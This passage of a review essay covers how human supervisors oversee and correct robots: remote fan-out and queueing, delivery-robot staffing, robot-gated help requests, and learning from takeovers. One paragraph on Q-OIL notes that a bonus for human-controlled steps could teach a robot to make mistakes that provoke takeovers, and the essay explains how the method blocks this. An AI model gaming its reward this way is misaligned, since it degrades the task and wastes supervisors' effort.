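4. The system hands over control when something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual at that moment.

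The first three points become stronger as the system becomes more reliable. Bainbridge also found it odd that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than a person, and then asks a person to judge whether it is doing the job properly.

The argument doesn't fit every robot equally well. An owner will still remember how to fold a shirt by hand if Memo does it for her, but she may lose, or never acquire, the skill of folding one by controlling a pair of grippers. A remote supervisor who takes over once a week has the same problem. When a laundry robot stalls, the supervisor also has plenty of time to think, unlike the operator of an overheating chemical plant.

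Bainbridge's argument has a further consequence for robots that learn from takeovers. Unlike an operator's clumsy rescue of a plant, a clumsy rescue of a robot becomes training data. As robots improve, takeovers become rarer, so each one is more valuable as data, but the person providing it is less practised and less prepared. The hesitant takeovers in *ROVE* came from skilled operators who had just started a planned session. Someone startled by an alarm after three quiet hours would presumably do worse, although none of the robot studies so far has tested this.

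### Taking control before understanding the scene

A supervisor can take the controls well before understanding the situation. The best measurements come from self-driving cars that return control to the driver. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) had 26 people take back control in a driving simulator, with no emergency and no deadline. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and generally took longer when they had been reading.

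In another simulator study, Natasha Merat and four co-authors (2014) found that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after resuming control. A reaction time measured at the first touch of the wheel would have missed most of that period.

These numbers are only a rough guide to what to expect with robots, because drivers stay in the same seat and can see the road whenever they look up. The operator in *Robot Learning on the Job* could react in as little as two seconds because they had been watching continuously. A remote supervisor who switches to a robot for the first time that day has seen none of what led to the problem. They have to find out where the robot is, what it was trying to do, and whether it is safe to move, right after thinking about a different robot in a different situation. Each switch therefore adds the work of understanding a new scene to the work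 of shifting attention from the last one.

### How many robots one person can supervise

If robots work well for long periods, it is wasteful to give each its own supervisor. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich introduced a measure in 2003 for how many robots one person can handle, the *fan-out*. A common version is

fan-out = unattended time / time per intervention + 1,

where the unattended time is how long a robot can work before it needs help. If a robot runs for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, the fan-out is 600/30 + 1, or 21. After helping one robot, the supervisor has 10 minutes before it needs help again, which is enough time for 20 others.

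The schedule only works if the robots need help one at a time. Twenty-one interventions of 30 seconds fill the whole cycle of 10 minutes and 30 seconds, so the supervisor gets no break, and each robot must need help exactly when the previous intervention ends. Real robots will sometimes need help at the same time, and then all but one must wait.

A standard queueing calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each robot still averages 10 minutes of running and 30 seconds of needing help, but both times vary randomly (exponentially distributed), and the supervisor helps robots in the order they stop.

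| Robots | Share of time the supervisor spends helping | Average wait before help starts | Robots stopped at any moment, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 19 seconds | 0.8 |
| 15 | 67% | 42 seconds | 1.6 |
| 21 | 87% | 95 seconds | 3.6 |

When one supervisor looks after 21 robots, a robot waits about three times as long as the help takes, and 84% of requests arrive while the supervisor is busy. One person can look after 12 robots if the average wait must be no more than 30 seconds. Whether a longer wait is acceptable depends on where the robot has stopped, since 95 seconds is harmless beside a laundry basket but not in the middle of a pedestrian crossing.

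Fan-out falls further when the supervisor has to regain awareness of a robot's situation before helping. If understanding the scene takes 30 seconds and helping takes another 30, each intervention lasts a minute and the fan-out falls from 21 to 11. If the supervisor still tries to run 21 robots, about 11 of them will be standing still at any moment.

Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) studied the same effect for drones in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. They accounted for the time drones spend waiting because of queues, reorientation and operators not noticing that a drone needs them. In their simulation, this lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, and the largest part of the drop came from operators losing track of the situation. Capacity fell by 36% even when the drones were automated enough that operators only handled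 exceptions.

The table is also optimistic in assuming that robots get into trouble independently. Delivery robots in the same neighbourhood meet the same lunchtime crowd and roadworks, and a weak mobile network can strand several at once. A supervisor who copes easily on an average afternoon may therefore be overwhelmed at noon, when many robots need help at the same time.

### What delivery robots need in practice

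Some of the few published figures on staffing come from sidewalk delivery robots. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports Woowa Brothers' figures for its robots in the Gangnam district of Seoul. The company, which runs the South Korean delivery platform Baemin, started the service in February 2025 with four robots and now has more than 20, which work 14 hours a day. They cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention, and interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of their initial level. One remote operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start.

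The last two figures are consistent. The fan-out is the length of a robot's full cycle divided by the time per intervention. If robots need help one-eighth as often, and each intervention takes as long as before, the fan-out rises eightfold, from two or three to between 16 and 24. But the company also stopped having operators watch every robot continuously, and its system now assigns them a task when a robot needs intervention. The original limit of two or three robots may have come from the watching rather than the interventions.

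"Can oversee" also describes capacity. A fleet of just over 20 robots is about as many as the company says one person can handle, so there has been little chance to see what happens with more. Lee gives no waiting times, which would show whether the operator is comfortable or nearly overloaded.

The 99.2% is a share of distance, which is a reasonable measure of how well the robots drive but a poor measure of how busy the operator is. The robots drive more than 7,000 km a month unaided, so the remaining 0.8% is about 56 km. At a walking pace of 5 km per hour, a person could steer that distance in less than half an hour of each 14-hour day. That estimate leaves out the time operators spend on robots that aren't moving. A robot stuck at a kerb could occupy an operator for ten minutes without lowering the percentage.

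Serve Robotics, a large American operator, has published less. Jake Streeter, its head of safety, describes the process in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (2026). When a robot detects that it can't proceed safely, it alerts a remote supervisor, who gives it guidance. If it detects an impact, the case goes immediately to a supervisor and then, if necessary, to an incident team. BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* points out that the savings depend on how often supervisors have to step in, and that Serve had not disclosed the rate.

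In December 2026 Serve announced a new learned driving policy. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the early rollout cut supervisor interventions by a third and raised speeds by more than 50% in difficult, crowded places. The starting number of interventions is unknown, so the supervisor's workload is too. It also matters whether the reduction is per kilometre or per hour. If a robot needed three interventions per kilometre at 4 km per hour and now needs two at 6 km per hour, it needs a third fewer per kilometre, but the supervisor still steps in 12 times an hour. A robot takes up less of the supervisor's day only if the reduction is per hour.

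### Work that moves to other people

Company figures on remote operators don't count the other people who keep the robots running. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, spent over 120 hours in two test districts in Seoul, walking alongside delivery robots and interviewing the people around them. They found staff who followed the robots on foot, dressed to blend into the crowd and carrying smartphones and controllers. These workers drove the robots to their standby positions each morning, adjusted routes and speeds, and fixed faults. During deliveries they hid in nearby buildings and came out only if a customer needed help.

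Other work had moved to shops and restaurants. Human couriers walk in, pick up the order and find room for it, but with a robot, the staff had to carry the food outside, load it, watch a separate app, and split large orders between several robots. If they were slow to open the lid, the app beeped until someone telephoned. "I'm alone at the counter and can't keep up," one worker said. Some shops stopped accepting robot orders when they were busy.

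The robot interrupts the shop worker as it would a supervisor, though she is not one in the usual sense, and no intervention rate includes her effort. Passers-by also help the robots. Cheon and Shin describe pedestrians routinely stepping aside for them, and a driver who moved his cart at lunchtime because he knew that two robots were about to pass.

These observations come from two public test projects that may have had different robots and rules, so they don't contradict Woowa's figures. The followers were also not always there. One building manager took a young man walking behind a robot as a sign that it was a test day. But the fieldwork shows that a service can need fewer remote operators without needing less human attention overall. To know whether total attention has fallen, one would also have to count the followers and the minutes at the counter.

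### The argument for implicit feedback

If attention is the scarce resource, it seems wasteful to spend it on telling the robot things that it could find out by other means. This is the main practical argument for implicit feedback. It has three premises:

1. Deliberate feedback uses attention that people have little of.
2. People reveal what they want anyway, by when they step in, how they do their own work and how they react.
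3. Robots can read this behaviour reliably enough to act on it.

If all three are true, robots should learn from what people do anyway and ask them for less.

The evidence on watching and fan-out supports the first premise, as does the fact that people may have pressed buttons less over time in Candon's games. It supports the second less well, because many of the revealing behaviours also require attention. A supervisor who has stopped looking will not step in when it would be informative or frown at a crooked sleeve, so their silence is weak evidence that all is well. Implicit feedback of this kind saves the effort of correcting but not the effort of watching, which is often greater. What people do in their own part of a job doesn't require watching the robot, since they can sort the shirts on their side of the bed without looking at it.

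Monitoring people for implicit feedback can also burden them. Participants in *Attune* worried about privacy, and Zhou and colleagues warn that employers could use records of an operator's gaze for workplace surveillance. A supervisor who knows that the robot interprets every glance may start to control where they look, which takes effort and means the feedback is no longer strictly implicit.

The third premise is empirical, and whether it holds probably depends on whether the feedback is a takeover, a neatly sorted pile or a facial expression. Takeovers are the easiest case because robots already record them. The delivery company Coco says in *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy* that it is developing models that learn from each takeover and come to anticipate what the operator intends. In *From Imitation to Alignment*, training a navigation policy for sidewalk robots on corrective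 takeovers lowered the rate of interventions on real sidewalks by 40.0%, or by 52.1% on a normalized measure.

One way to reduce the burden on supervisors is to infer more from each thing they do. The other is to ask them for help less often, by letting the robot work alone until it judges that it needs help, as robots now do for Woowa's operators. This second approach frees people from watching the robot, which inference mostly does not, but the robot must then detect its own mistakes.

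## Letting the robot decide when to ask for help

If a robot can detect that it is in trouble, people can still correct it explicitly without watching it all day. Researchers call this arrangement *robot-gated*, as opposed to human-gated, because the robot decides when to ask for help. Most robot-gated systems repeat the same cycle:

1. The robot calculates a number that should be high when it is likely to fail, such as how unsure it is about its next movement.
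2. It compares this number with a threshold and carries on if the number is lower.
3. If the number is higher, the robot calls a person, who takes control or answers a question.
4. A second test determines when the robot gets control back.

With a low threshold, the robot interrupts people for nothing. With a high one, it drops the shirt without asking.

### Setting the threshold from a budget

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks for help if a situation fails either of two tests. The supervisor sets a budget for requests, and the method calculates the tests' thresholds from it.

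The first test measures *novelty* as the variance among the movements output by several copies of the policy, each trained on a different random sample of the demonstrations. The copies output nearly the same movement in a familiar situation but different movements in an unfamiliar one.

The second test measures *risk*, because familiar situations can also be hard. A robot that threads a ring onto a peg has seen the peg many times but may still jam the ring against it. A value function estimates the robot's chance of completing the task from its current position, with a discount for delay. Risk is 1 minus that estimate. The robot uses this test only in familiar situations, since the estimate is unreliable in unfamiliar ones.

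If the supervisor accepts requests in 1% of time steps and the robot has recorded 10,000 steps, the system sorts those steps by risk and sets the threshold so that only the riskiest 100 exceed it. It does the same for novelty. The robot gets control back when its risk falls below the median and its proposed movement is close to what the person is doing.

In a simulated ring-and-peg task with a 1% budget for asking for help, the robot asked because of novelty in 1.15% of steps and because of risk in 0.79%. Each rate is near 1%, but together they are almost twice the budget. The thresholds for novelty and risk also depend on past experience, so a robot that moves to a new home could exceed them much more often.

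The budget limits how often the robot asks for help but not how long each intervention lasts. During training, ThriftyDAgger needed fewer interventions per successful episode than HG-DAgger (0.88 compared with 1.49) but more human actions (43.6 compared with 20.3). After training, its policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. Some of this advantage may come from the additional human data. Leaving out either of ThriftyDAgger's two tests lowered the number of successes to 49.

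The gap was smaller on a real surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs. Without human help, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger's in 10, after similar amounts of human control during training. When people could help, both policies succeeded every time.

### The burden of being interrupted

Spencer and colleagues object that robot-gated control can burden people more than steady control. People are sensitive to delays and timing when they share control with a machine, and the robot sporadically demands immediate action. Frequent handovers can also make the robot's movements unstable, just as a driver handed the wheel for an instant in the middle of a skid may well make it worse. Spencer and colleagues therefore prefer human-gated control, although they concede that it reduces the need for alertness without removing it.

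One response is to make the interruptions fewer and longer. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) explicitly counts the time spent switching control. Let L be the time a switch in one direction takes, measured in robot actions. Ten interventions of two actions each involve 20 switches and take 20L + 20. Two interventions of ten actions each take only 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as ten actions, the totals are 220 and 60.

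LazyDAgger reduces switching between robot and human control by using separate thresholds for asking for help and returning control. An earlier method, SafeDAgger, predicts how far the robot's action is from what the supervisor would do and uses one threshold for both decisions, so control flips back and forth when the prediction hovers around that threshold. LazyDAgger returns control only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. During an intervention, it doesn't need to predict this difference because it can compare the robot's proposed action with the supervisor's actual one.

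In a test on a real robot that smoothed, aligned and folded a piece of fabric, LazyDAgger succeeded in eight of ten trials and SafeDAgger in two. LazyDAgger needed 21 switches and 43 human actions, while SafeDAgger needed 53 switches and 34 human actions. LazyDAgger therefore takes less of the human's time overall whenever a switch takes more than 0.28 times as long as an action, which is almost always the case.

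The ThriftyDAgger study tested the effect on people by having ten participants supervise three simulated robots that threaded rings onto pegs. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a robot asked for help. With HG-DAgger, they watched the robots throughout and had no game.

| Average per session | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
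| Tasks the robots completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Interventions | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Card pairs found | No game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed almost twice as many tasks as with HG-DAgger, even though the participants were also playing a game. Participants reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. Hoque and colleagues suggest that SafeDAgger's frequent switches frustrated people, which fits the objection. But the study also indicates that a few well-timed requests can be easier on people than watching several robots. The study was small and didn't test whether this also holds for a single robot.

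The stability problem is harder to address. LazyDAgger assumes that the robot can pause while it waits for a person, which is reasonable for a robot holding a towel but not for a fast-moving car.

A robot can also avoid real-time demands on people by asking for help later. *VR-DAgger* (2026) looks through each failed run for the three moments when the policy was most uncertain, and shows the person short clips of them to correct in virtual reality. The person no longer has to watch whole runs to find the mistakes, but the corrections come too late to save the failed run.

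### Sharing a few people among many robots

When several robots ask for help at once, the system also has to decide which one gets it first. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives every robot a priority score and sends each free supervisor to the highest-scoring robot that has no help yet. A supervisor stays for a minimum time, which limits switching. Robots with a score of zero get no help, even if someone is free.

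The team's own scoring rule puts robots that have stopped and need a physical reset first, then uncertain robots, then those at risk of needing a reset. Early in training, it ignores stopped robots because they would soon get stuck again under a weak policy. People spend the time saved on resets giving demonstrations to the other robots.

To compare such rules, the team introduced a measure called *return on human effort*:

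return on human effort = (people / robots) × total reward / (1 + time people spend helping)

Suppose ten people supervise 100 robots that complete 3,000 tasks, each worth 1 point, and the people spend 299 units of time helping. The return is (10/100) × 3,000 / (1 + 299), or 1. If the robots complete the same tasks with 149 units of help, the return doubles to 2.

With 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors, Hoque and colleagues' rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of competing rules. But the supervisors were computer programs that understood every situation perfectly and switched between robots instantly. With four real robot arms and two people, the rule was only slightly better than the others. According to Hoque and colleagues, one reason is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, so a robot can be uncertain about which to copy without needing help. The measure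 of return also leaves out the time people spend standing by, counting only the time they spend helping.

### Asking a question instead of handing over control

A robot that doesn't know which bowl to put in the microwave needs an answer rather than a takeover. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed KnowNo for robots whose steps a language model plans. It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a guaranteed error rate:

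1. The researchers collect example situations, typically 400, and label the right next step in each.
2. For each example, the language model assigns probabilities to several possible steps, including "an option not listed here". The system records the probability of the right one.
3. To achieve 85% success, the system finds a cut-off that about 85% of these recorded probabilities reach.
4. In use, the robot keeps every option that reaches the cut-off. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

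Suppose the cut-off is 0.30. If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.38, both are above the cut-off, so the robot asks for help. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, it uses the plastic bowl without asking.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because the cut-off comes from how the model did on real examples. With a poor model, the robot just asks more questions. GPT-3.5 was biased towards options labelled D and E. In tests without a physical robot, it still met an 85% target, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

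On a real arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, the robot completed 74% of tasks with KnowNo, close to the 75% target, compared with 38% without help. With KnowNo, it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, because the method lets the robot ask as often as necessary to reach a chosen success rate. ThriftyDAgger instead limits the number of requests, without setting a success rate.

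The guarantee assumes that new situations resemble the examples, that the person answers correctly, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the last assumption. Their robot's policy proposes several movements, and a *world model*, a network that predicts what the cameras would see, predicts the result of each. A vision-language model describes the results and estimates which one fits the instruction. In the team's example, the robot has to put a block in a hole:

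| Instruction | Back left hole | Back right hole | Failed insertion | None of these | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the back left hole | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Carries out the movement |
| Use the hole on the side of my dominant hand | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.15 | Asks "left or right?" |
| Use the front left hole | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.87 | Requests a takeover |

Conformal prediction again sets the cut-off. The robot asks for takeovers only on tasks it can't do, and learns from them with a residual policy. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement on ambiguous instructions over methods that rely on the model's raw judgments.

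### Telling doubt from choice

ThriftyDAgger's novelty test works poorly when a task has several good solutions. If half the demonstrations go left around an obstacle and half go right, copies of the policy may disagree about the direction even though each copy's plan is good, so the robot asks for help it doesn't need.

*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) avoids this by using the training error of a diffusion policy. The robot generates a movement, adds random noise to it, and measures the policy's error in identifying that noise. The error is low for familiar movements in either direction and high when the situation is unfamiliar. The robot asks for help only if the error stays above a threshold for several steps in a row, so brief spikes don't trigger a request.

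In simulation, Diff-DAgger's requests for help predicted failures better than ThriftyDAgger's. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms, was 22.6% higher. With the same number of expert demonstrations, its policies also performed 25.2% better on average than those of other methods on tasks that used camera images, such as stacking cubes and putting bread in a toaster with a real arm.

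But sometimes a robot has reason to ask for help when it has several good options. *Uncertainty Comes for Free* (He, Cao and Ciocarlie, 2025) trained a policy to open any of three drawers. All three are correct according to the training data, but the person wants a particular one. The method samples positions around the gripper and calculates which direction the policy would move from each. It groups similar directions, and the robot asks for help if the groups point different ways or the directions within them vary widely. Two groups that point the same way add 0 to the method's uncertainty score, and two that point in opposite directions add 2.

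The team measured how many steps of human control each method needed for the robot to succeed every time in simulation:

| Task | He and colleagues | Diff-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Length of the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting unfamiliar objects | 16.9 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 76.6 |
| Stacking cups | 5.4 | 32.0 | 21.2 | 147.8 |
| Opening the right drawer | 8.0 | 16.0 | 17.2 | 114.8 |

The policy never stacked the cups alone, but it could with about five steps of help at the right moment. Disagreement between options should trigger a request only if the person cares which one the robot picks, and neither uncertainty score measures that.

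### When the robot is confidently wrong

All these methods fail if the robot makes a mistake while its uncertainty is low. In both of LazyDAgger's failures with the fabric, the robot didn't ask for help although its action was far from what the supervisor would have done. KnowNo's guarantee doesn't exclude such cases, because it only limits the average failure rate across situations. It permits failures in 15% of situations, and those could all involve the same kind of bowl.

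One reason a robot fails to ask for help is that its policy has lost some of the options in its training data. *REALM* (2025), which decides what help to request from the spread of 50 sampled movements, traced many missed requests to this problem. The drawer policy had a milder form of it. Each drawer appeared in a third of the demonstrations, but over 100 runs the policy opened the bottom one 85% of the time, the middle one 15%, and the top one never. If it had settled entirely on the bottom drawer, its samples would all have agreed, even if a person wanted the top one.

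The uncertainty estimate can also be too low. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in flow-matching policies, which build up a movement in many small steps. The same slightly wrong network produces every step, so the errors can add up. An earlier estimator, BayesDiff, treats the errors as independent, so they mostly cancel out in its estimate. If each of 100 steps is off by 0.01 in the same direction, the total error is 1. If the directions were random, the total error would typically be about 0.1, and the variance would be a hundredth as large.

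The team proved that BayesDiff's variance estimate shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. In a simple two-dimensional test with 100 steps, the estimate was 1/46 of the true variance. The team's own method, which tracks the shared error, came within 1% of the true variance. On three robot benchmarks, this method matched or beat several other estimators.

A robot can also look for signs of trouble that don't depend on its policy's confidence. Muraleedharan and J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, have a robot ask for help when its learning stalls or gets worse, with a cap on total requests and a minimum gap between them. In principle, this would catch a robot that keeps making the same mistake with full confidence. In a simulated cube-picking task, the robot learned to succeed every time with half as many requests as one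 that asked constantly. But asking at random worked just as well with slightly fewer requests, so the experiment doesn't show that the timing helped. Muraleedharan and J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task.

People can also catch confident mistakes if they see the robot's plan in advance. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show the operator the gripper's planned path in a headset, so that the operator can take over before the error. They tested the method on four real tasks, with five correction episodes per condition. With a diffusion policy, its average success rate was 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. With a VLA, the figures were 76.9% and 57.8%. The two methods differed in both when corrections were made and how the policy learned from them, so the preview may account for only part of the gain. The preview also covers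 just 1.5 seconds, and someone has to watch it, which robot-gated control was supposed to make unnecessary.

A better uncertainty estimate would not help when the robot's confidence is justified but the person wants something else. If Memo had learned from thousands of demonstrations to fold shirts in thirds, it would be just as confident in the home of someone who prefers them folded in half. It would never ask, and the only sign of the mistake might be that the owner refolds the shirts.

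## What takeovers, their timing and silence reveal

A robot that is confidently wrong will not ask for help, but a supervisor who notices the mistake can still take over. HG-DAgger would then learn from the supervisor's actions at the controls and ignore the rest of the recording, which mostly shows the robot working alone. But supervisors also choose when to step in and when to leave the robot alone. Both choices are evidence of what they want, and providing it takes no extra work.

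### Expert Intervention Learning

Spencer and colleagues based their driving system, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), on a simple model of the supervisor. The supervisor considers some actions in some situations good enough and leaves the robot alone while it keeps to these, even if they would have driven differently. As soon as the robot does anything else, the supervisor takes over and steers it back.

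If people behave this way, the timing of a takeover labels the whole drive. EIL learns a cost C(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and the car always chooses the action with the lowest cost. Each label puts a constraint on the cost:

| Part of the drive | How EIL reads it | Constraint | Penalty if the cost breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot drives and nobody steps in | Good enough | C(s, a) ≤ 0 | The amount above zero |
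| The last 15 steps before a takeover | Bad | C(s, a) > 0 | The amount below zero |
| The supervisor drives | Near-optimal | C(s, a) < C(s, a′) for every other action a′ | The amount by which a costs more than each a′, added up |

Training adjusts the costs to minimize the total penalty. Suppose the car drifts towards a wall at a cost of −0.4, and the supervisor takes over. The penalty is 0.4, so training raises the cost of drifting. The supervisor then steers left, which has a cost of 0.2, while going straight has a cost of 0.1 and steering right 0.5. Only going straight has a lower cost than steering left, so the penalty is the difference, 0.1.

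The first two constraints use implicit feedback, and the third uses explicit feedback. When the supervisor is not driving, C only has to put each action on the correct side of zero, which is easier to learn than exactly how good the action is. Spencer and colleagues call C a value function that counts costs instead of rewards, but it does not add up future rewards as an ordinary value function does, as Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues explain in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), a longer paper on the method.

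HG-DAgger uses only the third constraint. Spencer and colleagues showed that a policy trained this way can copy every recovery perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require recovery. For example, a car might learn to steer away from walls without learning to keep to the middle of the road. With only the first two constraints, a robot could in theory learn to avoid takeovers from emergency-stop presses alone.

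The team tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp corner without hitting anything. The car started with very bad settings and one complete demonstration, and chose among 64 short paths at each step. It learned to avoid collisions from 311 steps of expert control, or about a minute of driving. Behaviour cloning still failed after 1,680 steps.

HG-DAgger needed less help than EIL. It used 223 steps of expert control and half as much driving overall. But it had learned mostly from sudden rescues, and its car weaved jerkily around the corner. After 24 rounds of training, EIL's steering was 38% less jerky. On the real car, the implicit feedback made the driving smoother but didn't reduce the supervisor's work. EIL needed the least expert control in simulation, but the simulated supervisor behaved exactly as the method assumes, stepping in whenever the cost of the car's action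 passed a fixed threshold.

In the simulation, a supervisor who stepped in at the slightest fault also kept the car from making mistakes it could have learned from, while one who rarely stepped in gave it too little information. In the 2021 paper, the team tried an inconsistent supervisor, a neural network that often scored similar-looking moments of a racing game very differently. Both EIL and HG-DAgger improved quickly at first, then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues think a human novice might have a similar effect.

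### Using the takeover as a penalty

EIL still copies the supervisor's driving, so it learns the supervisor's faults too. *RLIF* (2023) instead gives the robot a negative reward when a person takes over, and uses reinforcement learning to find behaviour that leads to fewer takeovers, so the robot need not copy the person. Nobody has to write a reward function for the task or mark attempts as successes and failures.

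If the value function discounts later rewards, as is usual, earlier steps get gradually less blame for the takeover. EIL instead counts the last 15 steps before the takeover as bad and all earlier steps as acceptable.

A clumsy takeover does little harm here, because the robot learns from the supervisor's decision to step in rather than from what the supervisor does next. This makes the decision more important, since a robot that makes mistakes while the supervisor is looking elsewhere gets the same reward as one that makes none.

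### When people step in

EIL assumes that people take over the moment something goes wrong. In *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons built errors into a robot arm's movements, such as putting a peg in the wrong hole or hitting an obstacle, to test how people respond. Eight people corrected the arm by pushing it, typically two to four seconds after the error began, so the recording before each push contained several seconds of bad movement.

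The researchers then tested whether a robot could learn from those seconds. Their robot represents a task as a map of how much time the arm should spend in each position. In the simplest version, a push adds the corrected path to the map. A second version also subtracts the movement before the push, and a third also subtracts the next 1.5 seconds of planned movement. When the robot carried a cup after one demonstration and four corrections, subtracting the bad movement reduced the cup's tilt by about 20% compared with only adding the corrected path. The benefit was smaller when the robot wiped a whiteboard.

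But people also pushed the arm when it was doing nothing wrong, and spent about as long correcting error-free runs as faulty ones. They knew errors were coming, and only a fifth to a quarter of the runs had none, so they may have started to see errors that weren't there. A robot that learns to avoid whatever it did before a push would unlearn good movements in such cases.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, studied what prompts people to take over from a robot. Eight people supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, and the researchers scored each moment with a separately trained value function. The arm's actions were hardly any worse when people took over than at other times, but people tended to step in after its progress, as measured by the value function, had stopped or begun to reverse. An arm that hovers over a can for several seconds may prompt a takeover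 even if none of its movements is a clear mistake.

A model based on recent progress identified 61% of the moments when people intervened, compared with 45% for a model based on how bad the current action was. But people intervened in only 17.5% of the moments the progress model flagged, compared with 11.4% for the other model and 8.4% for random guessing. Lack of recent progress therefore explains when people intervene better than the quality of the current action does, but it leaves much of their timing unexplained.

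### Learning from the timing

People also step in before a mistake if they can see it coming, so *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) shows the person where the robot is about to go. If the person takes over, the method predicts where the robot's action would have led over the next few steps. It then marks the person's action as better than the robot's, both in the current situation and in each predicted one.

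Suppose a car is heading for a kerb and the supervisor steers left. If the method predicts five steps ahead, that moment provides six comparisons, including some for positions close to the kerb that the car never reached because the supervisor stepped in. OHP-RL also learns that the person's action was better than the robot's, but only for situations that occurred. The method should not predict too far ahead, because the same action may not suit later situations. For example, a gentle turn might be enough now but too little just before the kerb.

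The timing of a correction can also help a robot work out what the person wants it to do. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used recordings of 120 people supervising a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. For each possible goal, their model estimates how likely a correction would be at that moment and how well the position and direction of the person's first movement fit the goal.

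Suppose the arm is heading for the red hole, and the person starts to pull it in a direction that could mean blue or green. If people correct the arm at this point 30% of the time when blue is right and 10% of the time when green is right, the timing makes blue three times as likely as green. The robot could then start helping before the person finishes the correction.

In the study, combining a correction's timing with its first movement gave a better estimate of the goal than either alone, as long as the correction came in the first 90% of the robot's path. With later corrections included, adding timing made the estimate worse. Timing also didn't help once the correction was over, because people usually let go of the gripper very close to the goal. Only about a quarter of the recorded corrections came early enough for timing to help.

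Wang and colleagues conclude that whether people step in depends on what the robot did earlier as well as on its current state. Their main comparison does not isolate the effect of earlier behavior, because both models received the robot's history. The rival model differed in using only one measure of the robot's movement. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), a follow-up, provides more direct evidence from 876 of the early corrections.

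The follow-up turns each correction into two sets of comparisons:

- **Before the correction**, the person's opinion of the robot is assumed to get steadily worse, so each moment is better than the next.
- **After the correction**, each point on the corrected path is better than the matching point on the path the robot had planned.

Wang and Fitzgerald trained one value function on the moments before corrections and another on the corrected paths. The first was better at forecasting when a correction would come, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds compared with 1.2 for the second. The second was better at identifying the goal. For five of the six models in the study, forecasts got worse when the researchers shuffled the order of the values leading up to the correction, so the order contains information that the values alone do not.

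The assumption of steady decline is crude. If a robot works well for eight seconds and then makes a mistake, the method treats those eight seconds as a gradual deterioration. Wang and Fitzgerald also tried letting the value rise to a peak before it fell, which seems more realistic, but this version did worse on both tests. All the runs ended in a correction, so the method forecast only when people would step in, not whether they would. The researchers have not yet used the value functions to train a robot.

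### Treating corrections as hints

The analysis by Teegavarapu and colleagues also casts doubt on EIL's assumption that recoveries are near-optimal. By their value function, people's actions during takeovers took about 3.2 times as many steps to reach the goal as the best action would have, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. The participants steered a simulated arm while watching two camera views, so people next to a robot might do better.

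Q-OIL, the method they built on these findings, treats a takeover as a hint about what to try. It uses reinforcement learning with a reward for completing the task and a small bonus for every step in which the person is in control. The bonus encourages the robot to explore what the person did without requiring it to do the same. Q-OIL also trains the robot to copy the person's actions, but only weakly.

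The bonus could easily teach the robot to make mistakes that prompt takeovers. An ordinary value function passes reward back to the actions that led to it, so such a mistake would get credit for the bonus that follows. With a bonus of 0.2 and a discount of 1% per step, the last mistake before the takeover would gain 0.198.

Q-OIL avoids this with two value functions. The first includes only the task reward. The second adds the bonus for the current step but uses the first to estimate everything after that step, so the bonus is never passed back to the earlier mistake. The policy learns from the second. As the robot improves and people take over less often, the bonus has less influence.

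When four people supervised simulated robots, Q-OIL did better than the other methods, while RLIF and HIL-SERL did not learn the tasks in the time available. On a real arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than the other methods', and it required almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all the training on that arm, so the results may partly reflect that person's habits.

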